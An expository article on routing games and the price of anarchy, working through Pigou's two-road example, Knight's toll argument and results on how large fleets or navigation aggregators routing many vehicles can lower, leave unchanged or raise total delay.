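# When a large automated aggregator's objective coincides with social welfare

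## Routing games, total delay and what counts as an aggregator

A routing game is a mathematical model of traffic, such as cars, freight or data packets, on a congested network where no one directs all the traffic. Transport planners use these models to decide where to add road capacity and how to set tolls, as Correa and Stier-Moses describe in *Wardrop Equilibria* (2010). Network engineers later adopted them for computer networks. In the classical version, a very large number of drivers each take the quickest route, and no single driver affects congestion.

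That version fits less well where one decision-maker picks routes for thousands of people at once. A navigation service can do this, and so can a robotaxi fleet, an airline with hundreds of flights at one airport, or a group of AI agents under one operator. Such a decision-maker is an aggregator, and the people or firms it acts for are its principals. An aggregator that crowds a road slows down its own clients, so unlike a lone driver, it has a reason to spread traffic out. How closely its routing then matches the public interest depends on how much of the traffic it controls, who else is on the road, and what it is trying to minimise.

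### Flows, delays and two benchmark patterns

A network is a set of junctions and the roads between them. An origin-destination pair is a starting point and an end point between which some traffic must travel. The flow on road a, written x_a, is the amount of traffic on it, and the cost function c_a(x_a) gives the cost that each unit of flow bears there. Cost usually means travel time, and it never falls as flow grows. It can also include money: Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, model freight companies and fold delay and price into one function by putting a money value on lateness. The cost of a route is the sum over its roads. Total delay is flow times cost, added up over the whole network:

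C(x) = Σ_a x_a c_a(x_a)

Individual users settle into a user equilibrium (or Wardrop equilibrium), in which nobody can save time by switching route. Every route in use between a given origin and destination then takes the same time, and no unused route is quicker. The system optimum is the routing pattern with the lowest total delay. The price of anarchy is total delay at the worst equilibrium divided by total delay at the system optimum, so a value of 1 means that selfish routing adds no delay. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) proves that with individual users, all equilibria of a given network have the same total delay. Specifying the worst equilibrium can therefore affect the ratio only when there are large players.

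The gap between the two patterns comes from external delay, the extra delay that one more unit of traffic causes to everyone else. If c_a' is the slope of the cost function, one more unit on road a slows each of the x_a units already there by c_a'(x_a), so the total external delay is x_a c_a'(x_a). A driver choosing a route considers only c_a(x_a) on each road. At the system optimum, all routes in use between an origin and a destination have the same sum of c_a(x_a) + x_a c_a'(x_a) over their roads. The optimum is therefore the pattern that individual users would reach if each of them internalised external delay, or counted it as their own.

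The formula is short, but measuring the quantity on a real street network takes a lot of computation. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) measure it by simulation in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. They run a day of traffic, delete one automated vehicle, run the day again with everyone else's route unchanged, and add up the differences in the other vehicles' travel times. Doing this for 400 automated vehicles over 10,000 simulated days of training would take four million extra runs.

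### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. One unit of traffic has to get from one place to another. A wide road always has a delay of 1, however many people use it. A narrow road has a delay of x when a fraction x of the traffic is on it.

The delay on the narrow road is never more than 1, and it is less than 1 as long as anyone stays off it. So everyone takes it, each driver's delay is 1, and total delay is 1.

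Now suppose someone could assign the drivers. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that with a fraction x on the narrow road, total delay is x·x + (1 − x)·1, or x² − x + 1. Its minimum is 3/4, at x = 1/2. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, which is 4/3.

External delay accounts for the whole loss. When everyone is on the narrow road, another unit of traffic there would have a delay of 1 and add 1 to the combined delay of the others. On the wide road it would also have a delay of 1, but it would not slow anyone else. Moving a few drivers to the wide road therefore leaves their own delay unchanged and speeds up the rest. Moving more drivers keeps reducing total delay until the narrow road's full marginal delay, 2x, has fallen to 1, which happens when traffic is split evenly. Nobody is worse off at this optimum than at the equilibrium, but drivers choosing for themselves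 would not maintain it, because a driver on the wide road could cut their delay from 1 to 1/2 by switching to the narrow road.

Pigou's example is the worst case among networks whose cost functions are all affine, meaning of the form ax + b with a and b nonnegative. In any such network of individual users, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, whatever the network's size or structure. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved this in 2002, and Correa and Stier-Moses give a short version of the argument. Below, x denotes the equilibrium flow and y the optimal one.

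1. At equilibrium everyone is already on a quickest route. So if travel times stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, no other pattern would be cheaper: C(x) ≤ Σ_a y_a c_a(x_a).
2. The right-hand side equals C(y) plus the sum of y_a (c_a(x_a) − c_a(y_a)), and that extra term is positive only on roads that carry more traffic at equilibrium than at the optimum.
3. On such a road, with slope a, the extra term is a·y_a(x_a − y_a). A product of that kind is never more than a·x_a²/4, which is at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium delay x_a c_a(x_a).
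4. Hence C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4, and so C(x) ≤ (4/3) C(y).

The worst-case ratio of equilibrium delay to optimal delay depends on the shape of the delay functions, not on the layout of the network, and steeper functions make it worse. If the delay on the narrow road is x^p instead of x, the total delay at equilibrium stays at 1 while the optimal total falls towards 0 as p grows, because diverting a small fraction of drivers removes nearly all the delay on that road. Cominetti and colleagues list worst cases of 1.626 for quadratic functions and 1.9 for cubic ones. Planners often use polynomials of degree four for real roads, and the general formula in Sakos's notes gives about 2.15 for those. The figure of 4/3 from simple examples is therefore not guaranteed to hold for an actual city.

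### From carts to communication networks

In Pigou's version, from the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), carts left alone would spread until the "trouble" of driving was equal on both roads. Shifting a few of them could help those left on the crowded road a great deal while barely slowing the other road, so a suitable tax on the crowded road would improve matters. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou meant the example to illustrate that a competitive industry with rising costs produces too much even when it does no harm to outsiders, though later writers took it as the founding argument for congestion charges. Pigou's general claim was wrong, and the roads did not illustrate it, because congestion is a harm to others.

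In *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924), Frank Knight replied by replacing the carts with trucks and asking what would happen if somebody owned the narrow road. No trucker will pay more, in time and toll together, than the cost C_1 of the free and uncongested alternative. If V trucks use the narrow road at a cost of C_2(V) each, the owner can charge C_1 − C_2(V) per truck and earns V(C_1 − C_2(V)). Revenue peaks where C_1 = C_2(V) + V C_2'(V), which is also the condition for the efficient split. In the worked example, the owner earns x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2. Knight concluded that the most profitable rent holds use of the road at the socially best level. The result depends heavily on the free alternative, which caps what the owner can charge, so it does not directly apply to a profit-seeking controller without such a rival.

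Knight also suggested picturing his result as "the owner of the road hiring the trucks", a phrase McDonald quotes. Such an owner is already close to an aggregator. Every minute of delay on the narrow road falls on a truck that the owner pays for, so the owner has no external delay to ignore.

Pigou dropped the example from his second edition, and transport economists revived it only in the 1950s. In 1952, the British traffic researcher John Wardrop stated the two principles that became known as the user equilibrium and the system optimum. For a long time, models used only one of them, so either nobody coordinated or everybody did. Harker (1988), in *Multiple Equilibrium Behaviors on Networks*, instead let the traffic of each origin-destination pair follow either principle, and he had freight as well as city traffic in mind.

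Most later work on large controllers builds on a computer networking model from *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*. Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993) observed that separate organisations increasingly shared the same links, with no single administrator. Each user in their model controls a sizeable part of the flow and can divide it among several links. They contrasted this with transport research, where a user controls an infinitesimal part, such as one car. They proved that an equilibrium exists, and that on parallel links between two points there is only one. For more complicated networks they gave an example with more than one, and Shimkin's *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing* describes later examples in which the players' costs differ between the equilibria. Because of these differences, the definition of the price of anarchy has to specify the worst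 equilibrium.

### The aggregator as a player, and what it minimises

Theorists call this model an atomic splittable game. "Atomic" means that each player is big enough to affect congestion, and "splittable" means that a player can divide its traffic over several routes. Each of the K players has a fixed amount of traffic to send, and player k chooses its flow x_a^k on each road a. The cost of using that road, c_a(x_a), depends on the total flow x_a from all players. In a separate family of atomic games, each player must put all its traffic on a single path. Results for those games, such as the finding that the price of anarchy can reach 5/2 with affine costs, do not carry over to splittable games. An operator with thousands of vehicles can split them across routes, so the splittable game is the right one for aggregators.

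Control of a large share does not by itself settle how an aggregator will route. That depends on its objective, and there are three main candidates:

- Each client's own time. The aggregator sends every client down the route that is quickest for that client.
- The clients' total. It minimises Σ_a x_a^k c_a(x_a), the delay of all its own traffic added together.
- Everyone's total. It minimises Σ_a x_a c_a(x_a), with outsiders counted the same as clients.

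A navigation service that minimizes each client's own travel time, using accurate information, reproduces the user equilibrium even if it guides every car in the city. In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) expect that navigation and ride-hailing companies may instead minimize their clients' total travel time, accepting slower trips for some clients because a lower average attracts and keeps customers. Such an aggregator, called a fleet when its units are vehicles, counts the delay its vehicles cause one another but not the delay they cause anyone else. A public authority would naturally aim to minimize everyone's total travel time. Yang, Zhang and Meng (2007) include all three kinds of player in one model in *Stackelberg games and multiple equilibrium behaviors on networks*.

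Other objectives lie between these or outside them. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) describes a fleet's objective by two weights, the first on human drivers' travel time and the second on the fleet's own. With weights of 0 and 1, the fleet minimises its clients' total travel time, and with equal positive weights it minimises everyone's. With weights of −1 and 1, the fleet is disruptive and counts other people's delay as a gain. Psarou and colleagues instead set the objective for each vehicle. Their routing software learns to minimise the vehicle's own travel time plus β times the delay it causes to others, so a vehicle with β = 0 is purely selfish.

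If one aggregator controls all the traffic, then x_a^k = x_a and its clients' total delay is the same sum as everyone's total delay. With any smaller share, the two sums differ.

### What total delay leaves out

In this literature, "social welfare" means only the lowest total delay for a fixed number of trips. Roughgarden calls this objective utilitarian. It adds up delays regardless of who bears them and, in its simplest form, gives everyone's time the same value.

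The system optimum can make some people worse off than they are at the user equilibrium. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025), on fleets of connected automated vehicles, gives a small example. One unit of traffic chooses between road A, which takes 1 + 2q when a fraction q uses it, and road B, which takes 2 plus the fraction on B. At the user equilibrium, two thirds take A and everyone travels for 2 1/3. At the system optimum, the traffic splits evenly, and A takes 2 while B takes 2 1/2. The average falls to 2 1/4, a saving of under 4 per cent, but half the drivers lose a sixth of a time unit while the other half gain a third. Total delay measures only the net gain. A company that needs to keep the drivers on road B as customers also has to consider whether they would accept the longer trip.

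Fixed demand is also a simplification. When roads are bad, some people take the subway or stay at home, and McDonald cites growing evidence that new highway capacity leads to substantial travel that people had not been making before. Correa and Stier-Moses show how to model this with a demand function that gives the number of trips at each level of cost. Total delay alone is then a poor guide to welfare, since it would fall to zero if nobody travelled. The model must also count what a trip is worth to the person making it. Shimkin describes a way to do this within the fixed-demand framework by adding an imaginary link that absorbs the trips not made, with a cost that represents the benefit forgone.

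Total delay leaves out people who are not on the network. A routing plan that saves drivers a minute by sending them down a residential street counts as an improvement, however much noise, exhaust and danger it brings to the people who live there. Pigou listed harms of this type in 1920 among the costs that fall on people outside a transaction. He did not list traffic congestion, but he included London's coal smoke and cited a report that it left the city only 12 per cent of its possible sunlight.

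## How much of the delay it causes a large controller takes into account

A fleet sends fewer vehicles onto a crowded road when each additional vehicle there adds more to the fleet's own total delay.

### The cost of one more vehicle

Suppose aggregator k sends one more small unit of traffic down road a while all other traffic stays where it is. The aggregator's total delay on that road, x_a^k c_a(x_a), then rises for two reasons. The new unit takes c_a(x_a) to get through, and it slows each of the x_a^k units that the aggregator already has there by c_a'(x_a). The sum of the two is the aggregator's own marginal cost, which lies between the cost to an individual user and the cost to society:

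- An individual user counts c_a(x_a).
- An aggregator counts c_a(x_a) + x_a^k c_a'(x_a).
- Society as a whole bears c_a(x_a) + x_a c_a'(x_a).

The aggregator takes into account the extra delay it causes its own traffic, x_a^k c_a'(x_a), but not the extra delay it causes traffic it does not control, (x_a − x_a^k) c_a'(x_a). If it controls a share s of the traffic on the road, then x_a^k = s·x_a and the omitted delay is (1 − s) x_a c_a'(x_a). This is a fraction 1 − s of the full external delay, x_a c_a'(x_a). A charge equal to the omitted delay would make the aggregator take the full external delay into account.

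Suppose a road carries 100 vehicles, the trip takes 20 minutes, and each additional vehicle slows every other vehicle by a tenth of a minute. One more vehicle adds 30 minutes to total travel time, 20 for its own trip and 10 in delay to the others. A fleet that owns 30 of the 100 vehicles counts only 23 minutes, because only 3 minutes of that delay fall on its own vehicles. If an empty back road always takes 25 minutes, moving a fleet vehicle there would reduce total travel time by 5 minutes but add 2 minutes to the fleet's own, so the fleet leaves the vehicle where it is. If the back road took 22 minutes, the fleet would use it, but a lone driver, who counts only their own 20-minute trip, would not.

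An aggregator compares routes by own marginal cost, just as a lone driver compares them by travel time. Wan (2012) proves in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* that at equilibrium, all the roads an aggregator uses between two points have the same own marginal cost, and no unused road has a lower one. The proof assumes that delay rises at a constant or increasing rate as traffic grows. This makes the aggregator's total delay a convex function of its own flows, so if no small shift can improve its routing plan, no other plan would give it less total delay.

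*The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks* (Battifarano and Qian, 2023) gives ride-hailing pick-ups at airports as an example of this. Any one driver and passenger would save time by meeting at the kerb outside the terminal, but many airports send ride-hailing pick-ups to part of a nearby car park, which wastes less time in total across the fleet.

The formula has the same form as one for partial altruism. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, describe earlier models in which a vehicle's cost on a road is c_a + φ x_a c_a'. The weight φ is 0 for a selfish vehicle and 1 for one that counts everyone's delay in full. An aggregator with a share s of a road therefore routes its traffic there as if φ were s, even if it gives no weight to outsiders' delay. Unlike φ, which the designer of an altruistic vehicle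 chooses, s depends on where the aggregator's vehicles and everyone else's drive.

When s is close to 0, the aggregator takes into account little more of the delay it causes than a lone driver does. Haurie and Marcotte showed in 1985 that as equal-sized players become smaller and more numerous, their equilibrium approaches the user equilibrium. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (Jacquot and Wan, 2018) extends this result to players who differ in size and preferences, and gives explicit bounds on the remaining distance.

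### When the aggregator and society rank routes alike

In the simplest case, one aggregator controls all the traffic and so counts all the delay it causes, which makes its objective coincide exactly with social welfare. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (2021), which models the operating systems that route vehicles, finds a price of anarchy of exactly 1 when a single system controls every vehicle.

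An aggregator that shares roads with outsiders can also make the socially optimal choice if the delay it ignores is the same on every route. Adding the same amount to every route's delay does not change which route has the least. Suppose a fleet divides its vehicles between two roads, and one more vehicle on either road slows every other vehicle there by a tenth of a minute. If each road also carries 40 local vehicles that have no alternative, the fleet ignores 4 minutes of delay per extra vehicle on either road, and its split is efficient. If the local traffic is 60 on one road and 20 on the other, the fleet ignores 6 minutes on the first and 2 on the second. It therefore underestimates the delay from using the first road by 4 minutes relative to the second, and sends too many vehicles down the first.

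Battifarano and Qian point out that the delay the controller leaves out need only be similar enough across routes for the same routes to rank best. The fleet's own vehicles then take the routes that are best for society, but individual users still choose by travel time alone. The whole traffic pattern is therefore optimal only if the quickest routes they take are also routes that society would want them to take.

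In the third case, the cost of every road is a constant r_a, which can differ between roads, times the same power p of its flow: c_a(x_a) = r_a x_a^p. Then x_a c_a'(x_a) is p times c_a(x_a), so society's marginal cost is (1 + p) c_a(x_a). This is the same multiple of travel time on every road, so travel time and social marginal cost rank all routes identically. Dafermos and Sparrow proved in 1969 that the user equilibrium is optimal with such costs.

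Altman, Başar and colleagues (2002), in *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs*, prove the corresponding result for large players who all send traffic from the same origin to the same destination. If each player's share of the optimal flow on every road equals its share s of total traffic, its own marginal cost is c_a + s·x_a c_a' = (1 + ps) c_a. This is again proportional to travel time, so no player can gain by rerouting. For example, with three units of traffic and two roads with travel times x and 2x, the optimum puts two units on the first road and one on the second. A fleet with one unit sends 2/3 down the first road and 1/3 down the second, and its own marginal cost is 8/3 on both.

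This result has limited use for actual streets, because a travel time of r_a x_a^p is zero on an empty road. The US Bureau of Public Roads function, which planners commonly use, includes the time it takes to drive the road with no traffic. Adding such a constant breaks the proportionality unless it is the same for every route. Altman and colleagues show that on parallel roads whose travel times are affine with equal constants, the players still divide their traffic in the same proportions as before.

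Having a single origin and destination also matters. Cominetti and colleagues give an example with three roads whose delays per unit of traffic are x, x and 2x, where x is the amount of traffic on the road. One company has 2 units to send and can use the first or second road. Another has 3 units and can use the second or third. If all the traffic were individual users, the total delay would be 10, which is the optimum. With the two companies it is about 10.5, just under 5 per cent higher.

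The loss comes from their unequal shares. Each company has one road to itself and takes into account all the external delay there. They share the second road, where the smaller company has about 21 per cent of the traffic and the larger about 79 per cent, so each ignores the delay it causes the other. Both therefore put too much traffic on that road, which carries 2.43 units instead of the optimal 2.

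### Pigou's two roads with one fleet

In Pigou's example, the wide road always has a delay of 1 and the narrow road has a delay equal to the traffic on it. Suppose one fleet controls a fraction f of the traffic, and individual users make up the rest.

1. As before, the individual users all take the narrow road. Together they are 1 − f units of traffic.
2. If the fleet adds y units, the delay on the narrow road is 1 − f + y. The slope there is 1, so the fleet's own marginal cost is (1 − f + y) + y. On the wide road it is 1, because traffic there slows nobody.
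3. The two are equal when y = f/2. The fleet sends half its vehicles down each road.
4. The narrow road then carries 1 − f/2. Total delay is (1 − f/2)² on the narrow road plus f/2 on the wide one, which comes to 1 − f/2 + f²/4.

| Fleet's share of all traffic (f) | Traffic on the narrow road | Fleet's share of the narrow road | Delay per outsider | Average delay per fleet member | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
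| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 14% | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33% | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Total delay exceeds the optimum of 3/4 by (1 − f)²/4, so it falls fastest while the fleet is small. A fleet with a quarter of the traffic removes 44 per cent of the avoidable delay, and one with half removes 75 per cent. With half the traffic, an operator who wanted to minimise everyone's delay could remove all the avoidable delay by sending the entire fleet down the wide road. Outsiders would then travel in half the time, but fleet members would be no better off than if the fleet did not exist, and a fleet that serves its own members sends far fewer vehicles down that road.

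In this example, a fleet reaches the optimum only if it controls all the traffic. Battifarano and Qian prove the same for any set of parallel roads where delay rises with traffic, unless the user equilibrium is already optimal. At the optimum, individual users would have to be on the quickest roads. The fleet would ignore the delay it caused them there, so it would move more vehicles onto those roads and disturb the optimal pattern. The result can fail in more complicated networks, where the fleet and the individual users may need different roads.

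### Why outsiders gain more than members

Compared with the user equilibrium, each outsider in Pigou's example saves f/2, while fleet members save only f/4 on average. The narrow road carries all the outsiders and half the fleet, and they each save f/2 because it has less traffic. The other half of the fleet takes the wide road and saves nothing, since the delay there is 1, the same as everyone's delay at the user equilibrium. When f is one half, outsiders receive two thirds of the total saving, although the fleet does all the rerouting.

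Wan shows that this holds in networks of parallel roads between two points if the delay on each road always rises with traffic, at a constant or increasing rate. Pigou's wide road has a constant delay, so it does not strictly meet that condition, but the pattern is the same. Individual users take only the quickest roads. An aggregator uses all of those roads too, but it may also put some traffic on slower roads to relieve the quickest ones, so its average delay is at least as high as the individual users'. If there are several aggregators, a larger one's average delay is at least as high as a smaller one's.

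Wan proves that whenever aggregators on such a network change the traffic pattern, outsiders and the members of every aggregator have a lower average delay than if everyone chose alone. Yet each member would do even better by leaving while the others stayed. In the example with f at one half, a member has an average delay of 0.875 and would have 0.75 as an outsider. If many left, everyone would benefit less, because the outsiders' delay of 1 − f/2 rises towards 1 as the fleet gets smaller.

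### Shares differ from road to road

An aggregator's share of the whole market is a poor measure of how much delay it ignores. In Pigou's example, a fleet with half of all traffic has only a third of the traffic on the narrow road, so it ignores two thirds of the external delay there. A fleet with a fraction f of all traffic has a share f/(2 − f) of that road, which is less than f until the fleet controls everything. As the fleet moves vehicles off the congested road, it bears a smaller share of the delay there, so it has less incentive to move more.

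An aggregator can have a much larger share of the traffic on a congested road than in the city as a whole. Consider two fleets in different cities, each with a tenth of its city's traffic. One spreads its vehicles evenly and has a tenth of the traffic on a crowded bridge, so it ignores 90 per cent of the external delay there. The other mostly runs trips across a crowded bridge in its own city and has 60 per cent of the traffic on it, so it ignores only 40 per cent. Their shares of quiet streets hardly matter, because an extra vehicle there slows almost nobody.

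Uneven shares also appear on a realistic road network. For Pittsburgh, Battifarano and Qian computed the smallest fleet that would bring about the system optimum while sharing the roads with individual users. This hypothetical fleet is spread across the network but concentrated on highways and major arterial roads. Between most origins and destinations, traffic is either all fleet or all individual users. A single citywide percentage would hide both patterns, so a regulator trying to predict the fleet's behaviour would need counts for each congested road.

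Those counts describe only the aggregator's incentive, because its own marginal cost is calculated with everyone else's route held fixed. This makes no difference in Pigou's example, because the individual users are all on the narrow road already and nobody is left to fill the space that the fleet frees. On other networks, drivers from elsewhere can move into that space, and Toso and colleagues show that a fleet may then need a minimum share of the traffic before it changes the price of anarchy.

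## How a single fleet can leave total delay unchanged or raise it

When a fleet takes vehicles off a busy road, individual users from other roads may take their place and cancel the benefit. On some networks, total delay is even higher than it would be without a fleet.

### Individual users fill the space the fleet leaves

Pigou's wide road takes the same time however full it is. Suppose instead that both roads slow down as they fill. With x units of traffic on it, road 1 takes x and road 2 takes 0.5 + x, and one unit of traffic is split between them. Individual users settle with 0.75 on road 1 and 0.25 on road 2. Both roads then take 0.75, so total delay is 0.75. The system optimum puts 0.625 on road 1 and 0.375 on road 2, for a total of about 0.719.

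If a fleet takes over 0.4 of the traffic, drawn from both roads in proportion to their traffic, it starts with 0.3 on road 1 and 0.1 on road 2.

1. The fleet's own marginal cost is 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 on road 1 and 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.85 on road 2. If everyone else stays put, the fleet does best by moving 0.05 to road 2.
2. Road 1 now takes 0.70 and road 2 takes 0.80. Individual users on road 2 switch to road 1 until the two times are equal again, which takes exactly 0.05 units of them.
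3. The fleet still has more vehicles on road 1 than on road 2, so it moves a few more, and individual users again move the other way.
4. The process stops when the fleet has 0.2 on each road. Individual users have 0.55 on road 1 and 0.05 on road 2, and the totals are back at 0.75 and 0.25.

Travel times have not changed for anyone, including the fleet's own members. Battifarano and Qian point out that if coordination costs anything, a fleet in this position would do better not to coordinate.

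The offsetting lasts only while some individual users remain on road 2. Until then, a fleet with a share f of all traffic keeps f/2 on each road. Road 2 carries 0.25 in total, so the last individual user leaves it when f reaches 0.5. Above that share, no individual users are left on road 2 to offset further moves by the fleet, so those moves change the total traffic on each road. When the fleet has x₂ units on road 2 and no one else uses it, the fleet's marginal cost is (1 − x₂) + (f − x₂) on road 1 and 0.5 + 2x₂ on road 2. The two are equal at x₂ = (0.5 + f)/4.

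| Fleet's share of all traffic (f) | Traffic on road 1 | Traffic on road 2 | Delay per individual user | Average delay per fleet member | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.750 | – | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.3125 | 0.688 | 0.740 | 0.727 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | – | 0.719 | 0.719 |

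In Pigou's version, a fleet with half the traffic removes 75 per cent of the avoidable delay. Here, a fleet of that size removes none, and removing 75 per cent takes a fleet with three-quarters of the traffic. The results differ because individual users here were already using the second road before the fleet arrived.

### The critical fleet share

Yang and colleagues noticed the threshold in numerical examples in 2007. According to Battifarano and Qian, total delay stayed the same as long as individual users controlled enough of the traffic, whether a fleet or a controller working for everyone routed the other vehicles.

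For parallel roads, Wan later found the exact threshold. Let w_a be the traffic on road a at the user equilibrium, W the travel time that everyone then has, and A the sum of 1/c_a'(w_a) over the roads in use. The critical fleet size, as a fraction of all traffic, is A multiplied by the smaller of two numbers:

- the lowest value of w_a c_a'(w_a) among the roads in use
- the lowest value of c_a(0) − W among the roads that nobody uses

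If the first number is smaller, offsetting ends when the fleet has displaced the last individual user from one of the roads. If the second is smaller, it ends when the fleet's marginal cost has risen enough that the fleet starts sending vehicles down an empty road. In the example above, A is 2 and the first number is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.5. It can be much lower. In Wan's example, where one road takes 10 + x and the other takes 1 + 10x, a fleet changes the pattern once it has more than a tenth of the traffic. In Pigou's network the threshold is zero, because the wide road is empty at the user equilibrium and takes exactly as long as the narrow one.

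Wan proves that total delay, the individual users' delay and the fleet's average delay all fall whenever the fleet grows above the threshold.

Toso and colleagues extend the threshold to any network with one origin and one destination. Suppose that at some fleet share, every route the fleet uses is one that individual users take too. Then total delay is the same at all smaller shares, down to no fleet at all. Their proof turns some of the fleet's vehicles back into individual users without moving them:

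1. The traffic on every road is the same as before, so every travel time is too.
2. The former fleet vehicles are on routes that individual users were already taking. Those are quickest routes, so the former fleet vehicles have no reason to switch.
3. The rest of the fleet is now smaller by the same proportion on every road. Its own marginal cost on any route is therefore a weighted average of the travel time and its previous own marginal cost. The routes it uses had the lowest value of both, so they have the lowest average.
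4. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Under the assumptions of the theorem there is only one.

The condition can be hard to check in practice, as Toso and colleagues acknowledge, because it refers to the routes each side uses at an equilibrium. In their numerical example with three parallel roads, the fleet has no effect until it controls about a quarter of the traffic.

They also prove that on parallel roads the price of anarchy never rises as the fleet's share grows. When the fleet recruits more drivers, no road ends up with more individual users than before, and the quickest roads do not get slower. The larger fleet could reproduce the old traffic pattern by filling the places that individual users gave up, so it chooses a different pattern only if that reduces its own vehicles' total travel time. The remaining individual users' trips take no longer than before, so total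 delay cannot rise.

This proof assumes that delay rises at a constant or increasing rate as traffic grows. A second assumption guarantees a single equilibrium that shifts smoothly with the fleet's share. Polynomials up to degree three with nonnegative coefficients and always-positive slopes satisfy the second assumption, but this class excludes the degree-four functions that planners usually use. Wan's result requires only smooth, strictly increasing and convex delay functions, so on parallel roads the conclusion does not depend on the polynomial's degree.

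Toso and colleagues leave open whether a growing fleet can raise the price of anarchy on more complicated networks with one origin and one destination. A growing fleet did not raise it in their simulation of a network with seven roads and four routes.

Offsetting also requires individual users to notice that a road has become quicker. *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (2026) adds uncertainty to the model of one fleet and many individual users. The fleet and the individual users receive messages about road conditions, and may not learn the same things. The fleet minimises its expected total travel time, and individual users take the route with the lowest expected time given their own message. In one example, individual users can receive either of two messages, while the fleet always receives the same one and so learns nothing.

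### When the two groups have different alternatives

On the two roads above, offsetting does no harm because the fleet's vehicles and the individual users swap roads. If the two groups have different origins or destinations, the fleet may move to a slower road than the one individual users leave.

Cominetti and colleagues give an example with two groups of one unit each and a shared road that takes time x when x units of traffic use it. The first group consists of individual users, who also have their own route that always takes 1.9. The second group has its own route too, which always takes 2.8.

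| | First group on the shared road | Second group on the shared road | Time on the shared road | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses individually | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.80 |
| Second group is a fleet | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.89 |
| System optimum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.90 |

When everyone chooses individually, the whole second group takes the shared road, and the first group joins it until the road takes 1.9. A fleet that controls the second group instead sends a tenth of its vehicles down the 2.8 route to speed up the rest. That would make the shared road quicker than 1.9, so the last 0.1 of the first group moves onto it, and it takes 1.9 again. Everyone else's travel time is unchanged, but the diverted 0.1 units of traffic now take 2.8 instead of 1.9, which adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to total delay.

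The fleet bears all of this increase. Its total delay rises from 1.90 to 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.99, while every member of the first group still travels for 1.9.

It would seem that the fleet should put its vehicles back on the shared road, but each pattern gives it a reason to act otherwise:

- At the old pattern, the fleet has one unit on the shared road, so its own marginal cost there is 1.9 + 1 = 2.9. The other route costs 2.8. If the first group stayed where it was, the fleet could move 0.05 units and reduce its total delay from 1.90 to 1.8975.
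- At the new pattern, the whole first group is on the shared road. If the fleet brought all its vehicles back, the road would take 2.0, and the fleet's total delay would rise from 1.99 to 2.00.

After such a return, the first group would start to leave, and the fleet's total delay would eventually fall to 1.90. But in this model the fleet takes everyone else's routes as given, so it does not anticipate this response. A fleet that could commit to keeping its vehicles on the shared road would avoid the loss.

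This network also has a threshold. If the fleet has only part of the second group and the rest are individual users, a fleet of up to 0.9 units (45 per cent of all traffic) changes nothing. Its own marginal delay on the shared road is at most 2.8, so it leaves all its vehicles there. A larger fleet keeps 0.9 units on the shared road and sends the rest down the slow route, so total delay rises as the fleet grows.

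The price of anarchy with the fleet is 3.89/2.90, or about 1.341. This exceeds 4/3, the limit for individual users when travel times are affine, and it refuted two earlier claims that large players could never exceed the limit for small ones. The gap widens when travel time on the shared road rises more steeply with traffic. If that time is x², x³ or x⁴, and the other two times are chosen to maximize the ratio, the ratio reaches 1.67 for x², against 1.626 with individual users only, 1.981 against 1.9 for x³, and 2.287 against about 2.15 for x⁴.

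### When the fleet gains at others' expense

A fleet can also raise total delay without any individual user changing route. Battifarano and Qian construct a toy network with two roads. Road 1 takes 50 + x and road 2 takes 10x, where x is the traffic on that road. 13 units of traffic can use only road 1, 2.75 units can use only road 2, and one further unit can use either. At the user equilibrium, all of the flexible unit takes road 2, which is also the system optimum because it minimizes total delay.

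Now one fleet takes control of 1 of the 13 units, all of the 2.75 units, and 0.05 of the unit that has a choice. It can decide only where to send the 0.05.

| | Road 1 | Road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time at the user equilibrium | 63 | 37.5 |
| Marginal cost to society | 76 | 75 |
| Fleet's own marginal cost | 64 | 65.5 |

Total delay would be lowest with the 0.05 on road 2, but the fleet moves it to road 1. The fleet counts most of the delay it causes on road 2, because most of the vehicles there are its own, but only a thirteenth of the delay it causes on road 1. The individual users who have a choice stay on road 2, which is still far quicker.

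The fleet's total delay falls from 168.000 to 167.9525, but everyone else's rises from 791.625 to 791.75, so total delay rises from 959.625 to 959.7025, or about 0.008 per cent. Battifarano and Qian call the example contrived and leave open whether the effect occurs on real networks. The example proves only that a fleet can do harm on a network that was working perfectly. Cominetti and colleagues give an example with a larger increase over the user equilibrium, about 2.4 per cent, but they also chose their numbers to produce a bad result.

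### A fleet that wants to help can still do harm

In a setting with a single origin and destination, Yi and Wei find that automated vehicles can raise everyone's total delay even when they try to minimise it. They also find that, as long as delays are convex, it makes no difference whether each vehicle decides for itself or one controller directs them all.

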